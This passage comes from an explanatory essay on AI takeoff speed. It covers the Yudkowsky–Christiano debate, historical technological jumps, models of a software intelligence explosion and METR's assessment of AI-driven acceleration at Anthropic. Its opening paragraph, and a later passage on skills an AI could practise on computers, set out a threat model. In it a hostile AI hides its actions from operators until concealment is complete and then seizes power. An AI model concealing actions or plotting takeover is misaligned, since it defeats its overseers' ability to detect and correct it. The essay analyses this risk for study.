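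Another of Yudkowsky's thresholds concerns an AI's incentives. An AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it does will probably wait, because they would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it acts. Its abilities might have improved only slightly in between, so a steady climb in ability would still end in a sudden attack. Christiano's argument about competition doesn't remove this danger, because it is about how useful AI systems are, not when a hostile one would reveal itself.

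Yudkowsky also doubts that investors will find the right approach in time. Even if companies are spending a trillion dollars on AI, he argues, somebody might put $1 billion into an unfashionable approach that nobody else has spent even $100 million on. He thinks new technologies often start this way. He accepts that AI might instead develop as computer chips have, through many small improvements and fierce competition, but refuses to treat that as the default.

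### How often have technologies jumped?

Both sides picked examples that suited them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, searched more systematically. Its researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, estimated how fast it had been rising, and expressed each new record in years of progress at that rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

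The researchers examined 38 trends. Of these, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained a jump of more than a hundred. Many of the older records are sparse, so an apparent jump may only reflect missing data. In 12 trends, or 32%, there was a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. Ten events accounted for all of these. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and quicker survey, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

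Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in technological progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion of a given size, so the cost of destruction may have changed much less than power per kilogram did.

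The study also found support for Yudkowsky's thresholds. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had enough range to make the trip. When one did in 1919, the record average speed for a crossing rose about fourfold at once. Anyone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

The kinds of trends that jumped give Christiano's view some support. Grace counts an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and nobody built a larger one for about four decades. Chess programs, which people were trying hard to improve, showed no jump of more than ten years, and neither did image recognition.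 However, Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them, which is the premise Christiano most needs.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. A jump in AI might therefore be followed by faster progress rather than a pause in which people could catch up.

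The size of a jump depends on the curve that researchers expect the old trend to follow. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early on an exponential curve. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates towards infinity at a definite date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. In the case of AI, Christiano expects hyperbolic growth. Even if he is right, someone who extrapolates at today's rate could experience the takeoff as a jump.

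### Ordinary growth, then sudden death

Christiano's essay described fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. In 2021, Yudkowsky said this wasn't his view and that he expected growth to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead" within seconds. In his view, there would be no economic boom because the AI would kill people before it had transformed their economy.

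He thinks growth stays ordinary because a lack of cleverness isn't usually what holds the economy back. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he points out, and most of the remaining delay is the wait for permission to sell it. Laws that prevent people from building houses would also prevent AI systems from building them. An AI that wanted to seize power wouldn't wait for approval, so it might end the world some years before regulators would have approved a true self-driving car that the same company could already make.

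Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips could all get better and cheaper without waiting for every regulator, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He thought world output would very probably grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. But he conceded that restrictions could themselves cause a sudden takeoff. If people were unable or unwilling to use AI in AI research for a long time and then changed their minds, he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely.

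What to do now depends on which view is right. As *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains, if takeoff is fast, the danger may never look more obvious than it does today, so researchers should work on the hard technical problems immediately. If it is slow, the situation will look very different later, and it makes more sense to strengthen governments and other institutions. Christiano was uncertain, giving fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

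### Why they struggled to find a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought that recent events supported his own view. Yudkowsky said that events from 2015 to 2020 had been even more abrupt than he expected. Christiano said that any predictions about those years that followed from Yudkowsky's views were much more wrong than right. He offered to settle the matter by betting on almost anything that would happen by 2025.

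Christiano and Yudkowsky found very little to bet on. Christiano had assumed that someone who expects AI to leap to world-ending power must also expect products that leap from nothing to $100 billion a year. By the end of the conversation, he understood that Yudkowsky expected bureaucracy to hold such products back. The world Yudkowsky expected could therefore look much like the one Christiano expected until shortly before the end.

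Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, an AI programming assistant that OpenAI had just released. Christiano thought its value might start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He could bet on "literally anything else" than Christiano's smooth curve, but he had no curve of his own to offer. They also worried that revenue was a poor measure of usefulness, because competition can keep prices low even for a very valuable product.

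Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gives a 5% chance of a jump in some field and Yudkowsky gives 15%. If no jump happens, that result was only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, times as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's, so a neutral observer's opinion should hardly change. Ten independent fields without a jump would favour Christiano by a factor of about three, while one jump in a single field would favour Yudkowsky by the same factor. They would have needed many such bets to learn much.

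A bet on the economy had a different problem. If output grew by 10% in a year because of AI, Christiano would win. Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first, and then nobody could pay him. (They did later find one nearer event on which their odds clearly differed, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

The exchange did clarify the disagreement. Christiano's central claim was that earlier systems would have been able to do practically the same things as the world-ending system. If a system could improve itself explosively in a day, he argued, a predecessor could have done it in a month, years earlier, and would have started the explosion. Yudkowsky denied that such a predecessor had to exist, because the dangerous system might be the first to cross a threshold. They therefore disagreed mainly about a late stage of AI development, and progress before that stage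 could provide only weak evidence about who was right.

### Gradual takeoff and short timelines

In 2021, a gradual takeoff was hard to reconcile with powerful AI within ten years, because a gradual takeoff takes time. Suppose that world output first doubled in a single year in 2031. For the takeoff to pass Christiano's test, a four-year doubling would have to begin by the start of 2027. Since output would at least double over 2030 and 2031 together, an eight-year doubling would also have to begin by the start of 2022 and be complete by the end of 2029.

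The growth could come late in those eight years. But if output rose by 3% a year for the first four, it would have to rise by more than 15% a year for the next four. In 2021, there was little sign that such growth was about to begin.

People who noticed the tension resolved it differently, depending on which belief they held more firmly. Someone might be 90% sure that takeoff will be gradual and 50% sure that powerful AI will arrive within ten years, and treat the two as independent. If they then decide that both can't be true, their probability of powerful AI within ten years falls to 9%, while their probability of a gradual takeoff falls only to 82%. Someone who starts with the two probabilities swapped ends up with 82% for powerful AI within ten years and 9% for a gradual takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned mostly in the second way and took his short timelines as evidence for a fast takeoff.

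Kokotajlo also reported that Christiano accepted the tension. He remembered Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years. Christiano's own words in Yudkowsky and Christiano support a narrower claim. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano replied that the prediction would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, but not if things merely felt crazy. If there were a Dyson sphere, important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed and he wouldn't put much stock in it. Christiano was discussing an extreme outcome within four years, but he did accept the principle that sufficiently early and powerful AI would count against the gradual picture.

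*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that the two beliefs fit together better if economic output responds late. One possible reason for the delay is that the tasks AI can't do limit how quickly the whole job gets done. Suppose a job consists of many equally long tasks that workers do one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. When AI does half the tasks, workers finish the job twice as fast. At 90% they finish it ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast. AI could take over tasks at a steady pace for years, and most of the economic effect would still come at the end. Gradual improvement in AI would then be compatible with short timelines, but without much of the early economic warning that Christiano expected.

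## Can AI research that speeds itself up run away?

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out how long each round of improvement takes. Economists who study innovation can fill this gap by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the effort to improve it grows. For AI, this comparison gives a number that determines, at least in a simple model, whether progress keeps speeding up or fades.

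The number matters most for a software-only intelligence explosion, which happens without more or better chips. A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can use a better training method right after testing it. If software alone can take AI from human level to far beyond it, takeoff could be fast even if each step is small.

### The returns to research

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality a fixed set of chips can run. Let *E* be the total effort that researchers have ever put into AI software. In suitable units, the model assumes that

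*S = E^r*

The exponent *r* is the returns to research, or how many times *S* doubles when *E* doubles once. For *S* to double, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If *r* is 1, that takes as much new effort as all earlier researchers put in combined, and if *r* is 0.5, it takes three times as much.

Once AI does the research, the effort it contributes each month is proportional to *S*, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Now compare two doublings in a row. The second requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the first, but twice as many researchers do it. It therefore takes

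2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the model gives these times:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
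| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 38 months |
| 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 148 months |

At *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total, including the first. At *r* = 1.2, they would take about 55 months. At *r* = 0.8, the total time has no limit, and progress slows.

Progress can still be fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the same factor and applied it to a case in which the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They considered this roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress at the time, which also benefited from more and better chips.

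The simple model leaves out crowding. Ten people working for one month usually achieve less than one person working for ten months, because they duplicate work and wait for each other's results. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, allows for this by multiplying the exponent by a number *p*, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their best guess for *p* is 0.3, which also accounts for research's need for computing power.

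Crowding greatly affects how quickly progress speeds up, but not whether it does. With *p* at 0.3 and a first doubling of 6 months, the explosion takes about five years instead of 20 months when *r* = 2, and nearly 15 years instead of 55 months when *r* = 1.2. An explosion in the mathematical sense can therefore be slow enough for people to live through many stages of it. With the same *p* and first doubling, it would take at least about 32 months, however large *r* was. It could finish within a year or two only if automated research started faster or suffered less from crowding.

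### Why efficiency never becomes infinite

Taken literally, the model with *r* = 2 predicts infinite efficiency after 20 months. Its predictions become absurd well before then. The thirtieth doubling would take about eleven minutes, too little time to train a new AI system and test whether it is better. The model predicts infinite efficiency because, in its equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately and efficiency has no upper limit.

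Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out what a true finite-time explosion would require. The answer depends mainly on the generation time, which is how long AI takes to design an improvement, build it and put it to work. If every round takes a month, AI can complete only twelve rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total gain stays finite however large the improvements are.

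AI could reach infinity by a definite date only if it completed infinitely many rounds of improvement before then. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Rounds that last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. The improvements also have to add up without limit, which they do even if each one is the same size.

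This kind of explosion would end when AI could no longer shorten each round of improvement. Even a very efficient AI has to wait for signals to cross its chips, and most kinds of improvement take some minimum time to train and test. If each round then multiplied efficiency by a constant factor, growth would become exponential, though still very fast. It would later level off as the software approached the limits set by the chips, the data or the type of algorithm.

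AI research that speeds itself up could be dangerous even if its growth can't become infinite, because the size and speed of that growth matter much more to people trying to respond. If the shortest possible round were a week and each round doubled efficiency, a year could include 52 doublings, an increase of more than a quadrillionfold. Forethought's 2026 paper points out that even running research at ten times the human pace, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

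The analysis also implies that a measured *r* above 1 over the last few years is evidence of an explosion but can't confirm one, because whether growth runs to infinity depends on the whole future path of returns and generation times.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They usually measure efficiency by how much computation an AI system needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If efficiency doubles every nine months and effort doubles every year, *r* is 12/9, or about 1.3.

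Much of the later work starts from an estimate of *r* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of algorithm ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

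In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for language models using two measures of research effort. Counting papers gave a central estimate of about 1.9. The second measure combined OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, with its spending on computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year. The efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year, so *r* came out just under 1 when computing power was given two thirds of the weight.

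They consider both measures of research effort poor. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from image recognition that language models now rely on. Counting one company's staff and chips misses the academic research the company builds on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*. The efficiency measure is also weak because it averages over several years and could hide a recent acceleration.

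A different problem is that a single number treats quantity and quality as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the best researcher in the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this by separating efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from capability, which lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in AI research. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

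Tadepalli estimated the returns to capability using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He calculated that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. His central estimate for these returns is 3.45, well above 1. For efficiency it is only 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. He then drew random values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws.

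The 49% is the share of draws that ended in an explosion, using ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of one. His more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress in efficiency, but happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need for experiments and training.

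The estimates are close to 1, and whether they fall above or below it depends on the data used. They are consistent with either an explosion or a fade, and they give little reason to expect the extreme case of *r* = 2.

### How guesses enter the estimate

Forethought's August 2025 paper arrives at its own central estimate of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's figure for image recognition step by step:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
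|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains can also buy more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompting and other improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to develop algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before AI research is automated | 1.2 |

One objection is that equations and simulations make guesses look like measurements. Only the first figure in the table is estimated directly from data. The evidence doesn't rule out that the first adjustment multiplies *r* by 1.5 rather than 2, and the second by 1.2 rather than 1.45. With everything else unchanged, the result would then be about 0.74, and progress would fade.

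The paper's 60% chance that progress will accelerate also comes from judgment. Davidson and Houlden centred *r* on 1.2 and made it equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of that scale lies above 1. A range centred on 0.8 and equally wide on that scale would have given about 40%.

Davidson and Houlden largely concede the point, calling the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and saying they put little faith in the specific numbers. Writing the guesses down still helps, because anyone can change an input and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a forecast based on unstated intuition. But a reader who sees only the final probability could easily miss that it comes from guesses.

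### From Davidson's 2023 model to years of progress in one

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy covered an earlier period, from when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could readily take over all of them. Its central quantity was effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software quality. Davidson guessed that training AI for all tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it for a fifth of them.

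In a simple version of the model, with no help from AI, people would close that gap in about eight years. When Davidson modelled human investment more carefully and included more bottlenecks, the time rose to about twelve years. Letting AI contribute to research and to the wider economy cut it by more than half, to five years. When he varied all the inputs, including the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, the median fell to about three years. The transition took less than 0.8 years in 10% of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another 10%.

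Davidson's later work uses a faster pace of software progress. In 2023 he put the doubling time for software efficiency at roughly a year. In March 2025 he and Eth put it at six months, and in August 2025 he and Houlden assumed three months, partly because they counted gains in capability as well as efficiency. He has also shifted his focus from the whole economy to software alone, with the supply of chips fixed.

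The scenario in the August 2025 paper begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but the same number of chips. Surveys of AI researchers and simple calculations suggested that software progress would be between 10 and 28 times faster than before. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They estimated that the remaining room for improvement equalled 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, by comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how far human learning is from the best possible.

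Their results are probabilities that software improvements compress many years of AI progress into a short time:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. They assume that software and chips have each produced half of recent progress, so it would take six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress from software alone.

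Much of this could happen without a runaway process. Suppose automated researchers made software progress eight times faster and the pace then stayed constant. After a year they would have made eight years of software progress, equal to four years of overall progress. Under the same constant-pace assumption, Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the initial speedup would give a 60% chance of at least three years of overall progress in one year and a 17% chance of at least ten. The full simulation, in which the pace can change, gives 57% and 18%.

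Acceleration matters much more over four months. In the full simulation, 41% of cases produce three years of progress in that time, and 12% produce ten years. At a constant pace, about 21% would produce three years and none would produce ten. The one-year figures therefore depend mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up, while the most sudden outcomes depend on *r*. The acceleration that companies have measured so far is more direct evidence about the initial speed-up than about *r*.

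### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test ideas to find out which ones work, and testing usually means training models. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the computing power used to run automated researchers, to run their experiments, and to train the next model. A shortage of any of these, or of human labour or data, could slow the loop.

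How badly a shortage of chips would hurt depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for the missing chips. If it is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. In a standard economic model that gives both inputs equal weight, an elasticity of *σ* allows research to run at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times as fast as today:

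| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up with the same chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Economists usually find that the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in other industries is well below 1. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, it could never run more than about six times as fast as today, and would slow from there as ideas became harder to find.

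Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. During those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more of it per researcher, the two can easily replace each other. The first version of their model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that limited computing power is not a serious obstacle.

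Their other version measures computing power by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can run. The largest models have grown so fast that the price of such an experiment has risen even though computation has become cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and Whitfill and Wu think an explosion would then be very unlikely.

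The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it makes the number of large experiments constant over time, which leaves only changes in staff to base the estimate on. The data also end before AI did much research itself.

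In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that evidence from factories is a poor guide to AI research. In the studies of other industries, labour grew perhaps twofold relative to machinery, whereas automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. Those studies also covered increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. Abundant, capable researchers could find errors before using any chips, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones. In the long run, people also redesign production around whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might do this within weeks.

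Davidson also points out that if more efficient software halves the computation an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Critics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that these don't come to need less computation because the largest models keep growing. But over the ten years before 2025, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments near that size were possible. Davidson notes that algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence against this version of the objection.

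It is less effective against the calculation by Ho and Whitfill, who assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which means there is no ceiling. They estimate that companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and conclude that labour alone provides about a third of the returns. Cutting *r* to a third of its value puts all of their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden only reduced *r* from 4 to 3 at the same step. If they had cut it to a third of its value, their chain of adjustments would have ended at about 0.5.

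This choice may matter more than any other in the debate. A company's budget reflects what human researchers cost and can do, so it might greatly understate what abundant AI labour could achieve. But it is one of the few relevant figures anyone can observe. Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite the shortage of chips. He thinks the shortage is more likely to stop an explosion in its later stages than at the start.

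### Training time and larger hardware

Training a leading model has typically taken months. If every new generation of AI takes that long to train, rapid progress in algorithms won't produce equally rapid progress in AI.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could train the next model in a third of the time and still give it ten times as much effective computation. Suppose the first training run takes two months. If each run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would take less than eight months in total. At 90%, the total stays under 20 months. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, need no new training run.

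But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable, so progress accelerates less. Forethought's August 2025 paper includes a version with this tradeoff, and its results hardly change. However, that version sets no minimum training time. If each model took at least a month to train, there could be at most twelve new models a year, and very fast progress would require large gains from each. Training time therefore seems likely to limit the last and fastest part of an explosion more than its beginning.

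Fixed hardware could also make good algorithms harder to find. Researchers have had access to far more computing power every few years, and some algorithms only become useful at a new scale. Each increase may have made new discoveries easy. In a software-only explosion, computing power stays fixed, so these easy discoveries stop.

Davidson and Houlden tried to measure this effect with two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI, which included progress at larger scales, found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied *r* by 9/16, which lowered it from 3 to 1.7 in their table. A single comparison in an older field is weak evidence for such a large adjustment, and the correct one for language models could be larger or smaller. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would help,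 such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and testing how well discoveries made on small models work on large ones.

In practice, companies would probably keep adding chips during an explosion. This would ease these limits and the shortage of computing power for experiments, so a forecast based on software alone is likely too low for AI as a whole.

### Does skill at AI research carry over to other fields?

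An AI that is superhuman at improving AI might be no better than people at diplomacy, medicine or military strategy. The danger it poses depends partly on whether its skill extends to other fields like these.

Progress in one area will probably spread to others, because a better learning algorithm can usually learn more than one subject, and larger language models have improved at many tasks together. Forethought's August 2025 paper assumes that this broad improvement continues and that each doubling of effective compute keeps raising AI's abilities as much as it has in recent years. In *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is sceptical of an intelligence explosion but also describes AI as improving broadly, rather than becoming superhuman in a few narrow areas.

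The main reason to doubt a runaway is that AI needs to find out whether its answers are right in order to improve. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program within seconds, so an AI can practise millions of times inside a data centre. Nobody can check a peace treaty or a business plan this way. Forethought argued in a 2026 paper that where no quick and reliable check exists, performance could level off even with unlimited effective compute. AI could then still be worse than people at some kinds of work after efficiency had reached its limit.

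More efficient learning can make up for scarce feedback only to a point. Suppose an AI needs the results of 1,000 medical trials to become excellent at designing them, and hospitals can run 100 at a time, with each trial taking six months. The AI would need five years. If it learned to get by with 100 trials, it would need six months. Reducing the number further would save no more time, because even a single trial takes six months. Simulations or old records might let it skip the trials, but only if they contain the information it lacks.

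The generation time in such fields depends on the world outside the data centre, so an explosion in AI research wouldn't immediately spread to every field. AI might become extraordinary at programming and mathematics years before it was extraordinary at running a hospital.

An AI could endanger people before it has every human skill. It could practise breaking into computer systems on copies of the software they run, at machine speed and with immediate feedback. Learning to manipulate governments or design biological weapons would probably require more contact with people or laboratories, although much has already been written about both. If a takeover mainly requires skills that AI can practise on computers, an intelligence explosion confined to software could be enough. If it also requires skills that AI can learn only by acting in the world, people would have more time and more chances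 to notice the AI practising.

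## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI does much of a company's research, the company should be improving its models faster than before. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published its results on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

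The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by its earlier pace, so a factor of 2 means the pace has doubled. Reaching that factor requires a labour uplift (how many times faster researchers work with AI's help) considerably higher than 2, because progress also depends on computing power.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Some of the scores came from unreleased models. However, Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR couldn't freely use those models or Anthropic's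 internal systems.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the same weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

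METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to remove any non-public information from the report. Its reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

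Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important questions. Even seeing the hidden evidence probably wouldn't settle them. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it.

### One score from many tests

The main published evidence is a trend in test scores. Single tests are poor for tracking it because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by Epoch AI, combines more than fifty tests into one score for each model.

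It does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. The method estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, and places both on one scale. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, their results on B connect the two, so A and C can still contribute to the comparison.

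According to the website Globaia, the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are set relative to these two. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 122, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 174. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes internal tests and unreleased models.

METR fitted two straight lines to the AECI scores of Anthropic's models. Before October 2025, the scores rose by about 15 points a year. Since then, they have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

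The interval covers the uncertainty in fitting the lines, but not the uncertainty about which models and tests to include or how to analyse them. When METR varied those choices, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged the overall figure to be about 2, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The factor fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers, and METR left open two explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025, in which case part of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or its competitors may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, which would make their early scores too high and 1.4 too low.

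The factor of 1.9 also assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, which it may not. If a point near the top represents only 70% as much real improvement as a point lower down, the recent pace is worth about 20 of the lower points a year, and the acceleration factor is about 1.35. Nobody can check this directly, because capability has no natural unit, and the top of the scale is the hardest part to measure now that Anthropic's models do so well on many of the company's tests.

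### A steeper climb or a single jump?

Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 15 points a year, but one year they also make a one-time jump of 14 points. They rise by 29 points that year, exactly as they would if the pace had nearly doubled. After a one-time jump, they go back to rising by 15 points a year, whereas at the faster pace they would keep rising by 29. A single year of data can't easily distinguish the two cases.

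Mythos, a larger kind of Claude model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, could have caused such a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation, with the same pace before and after Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) He argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation because they continue the steeper climb. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published for an earlier set of models, to 1.9.

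The scores on METR's chart could reflect both a jump and a real acceleration. In an informal reanalysis, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that they fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a climb 1.63 times as steep as before. The chart has so few models that this is weak evidence for any exact number.

Progress can also accelerate without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models came from a better training method that people had found. They started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

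### Anthropic's own estimate

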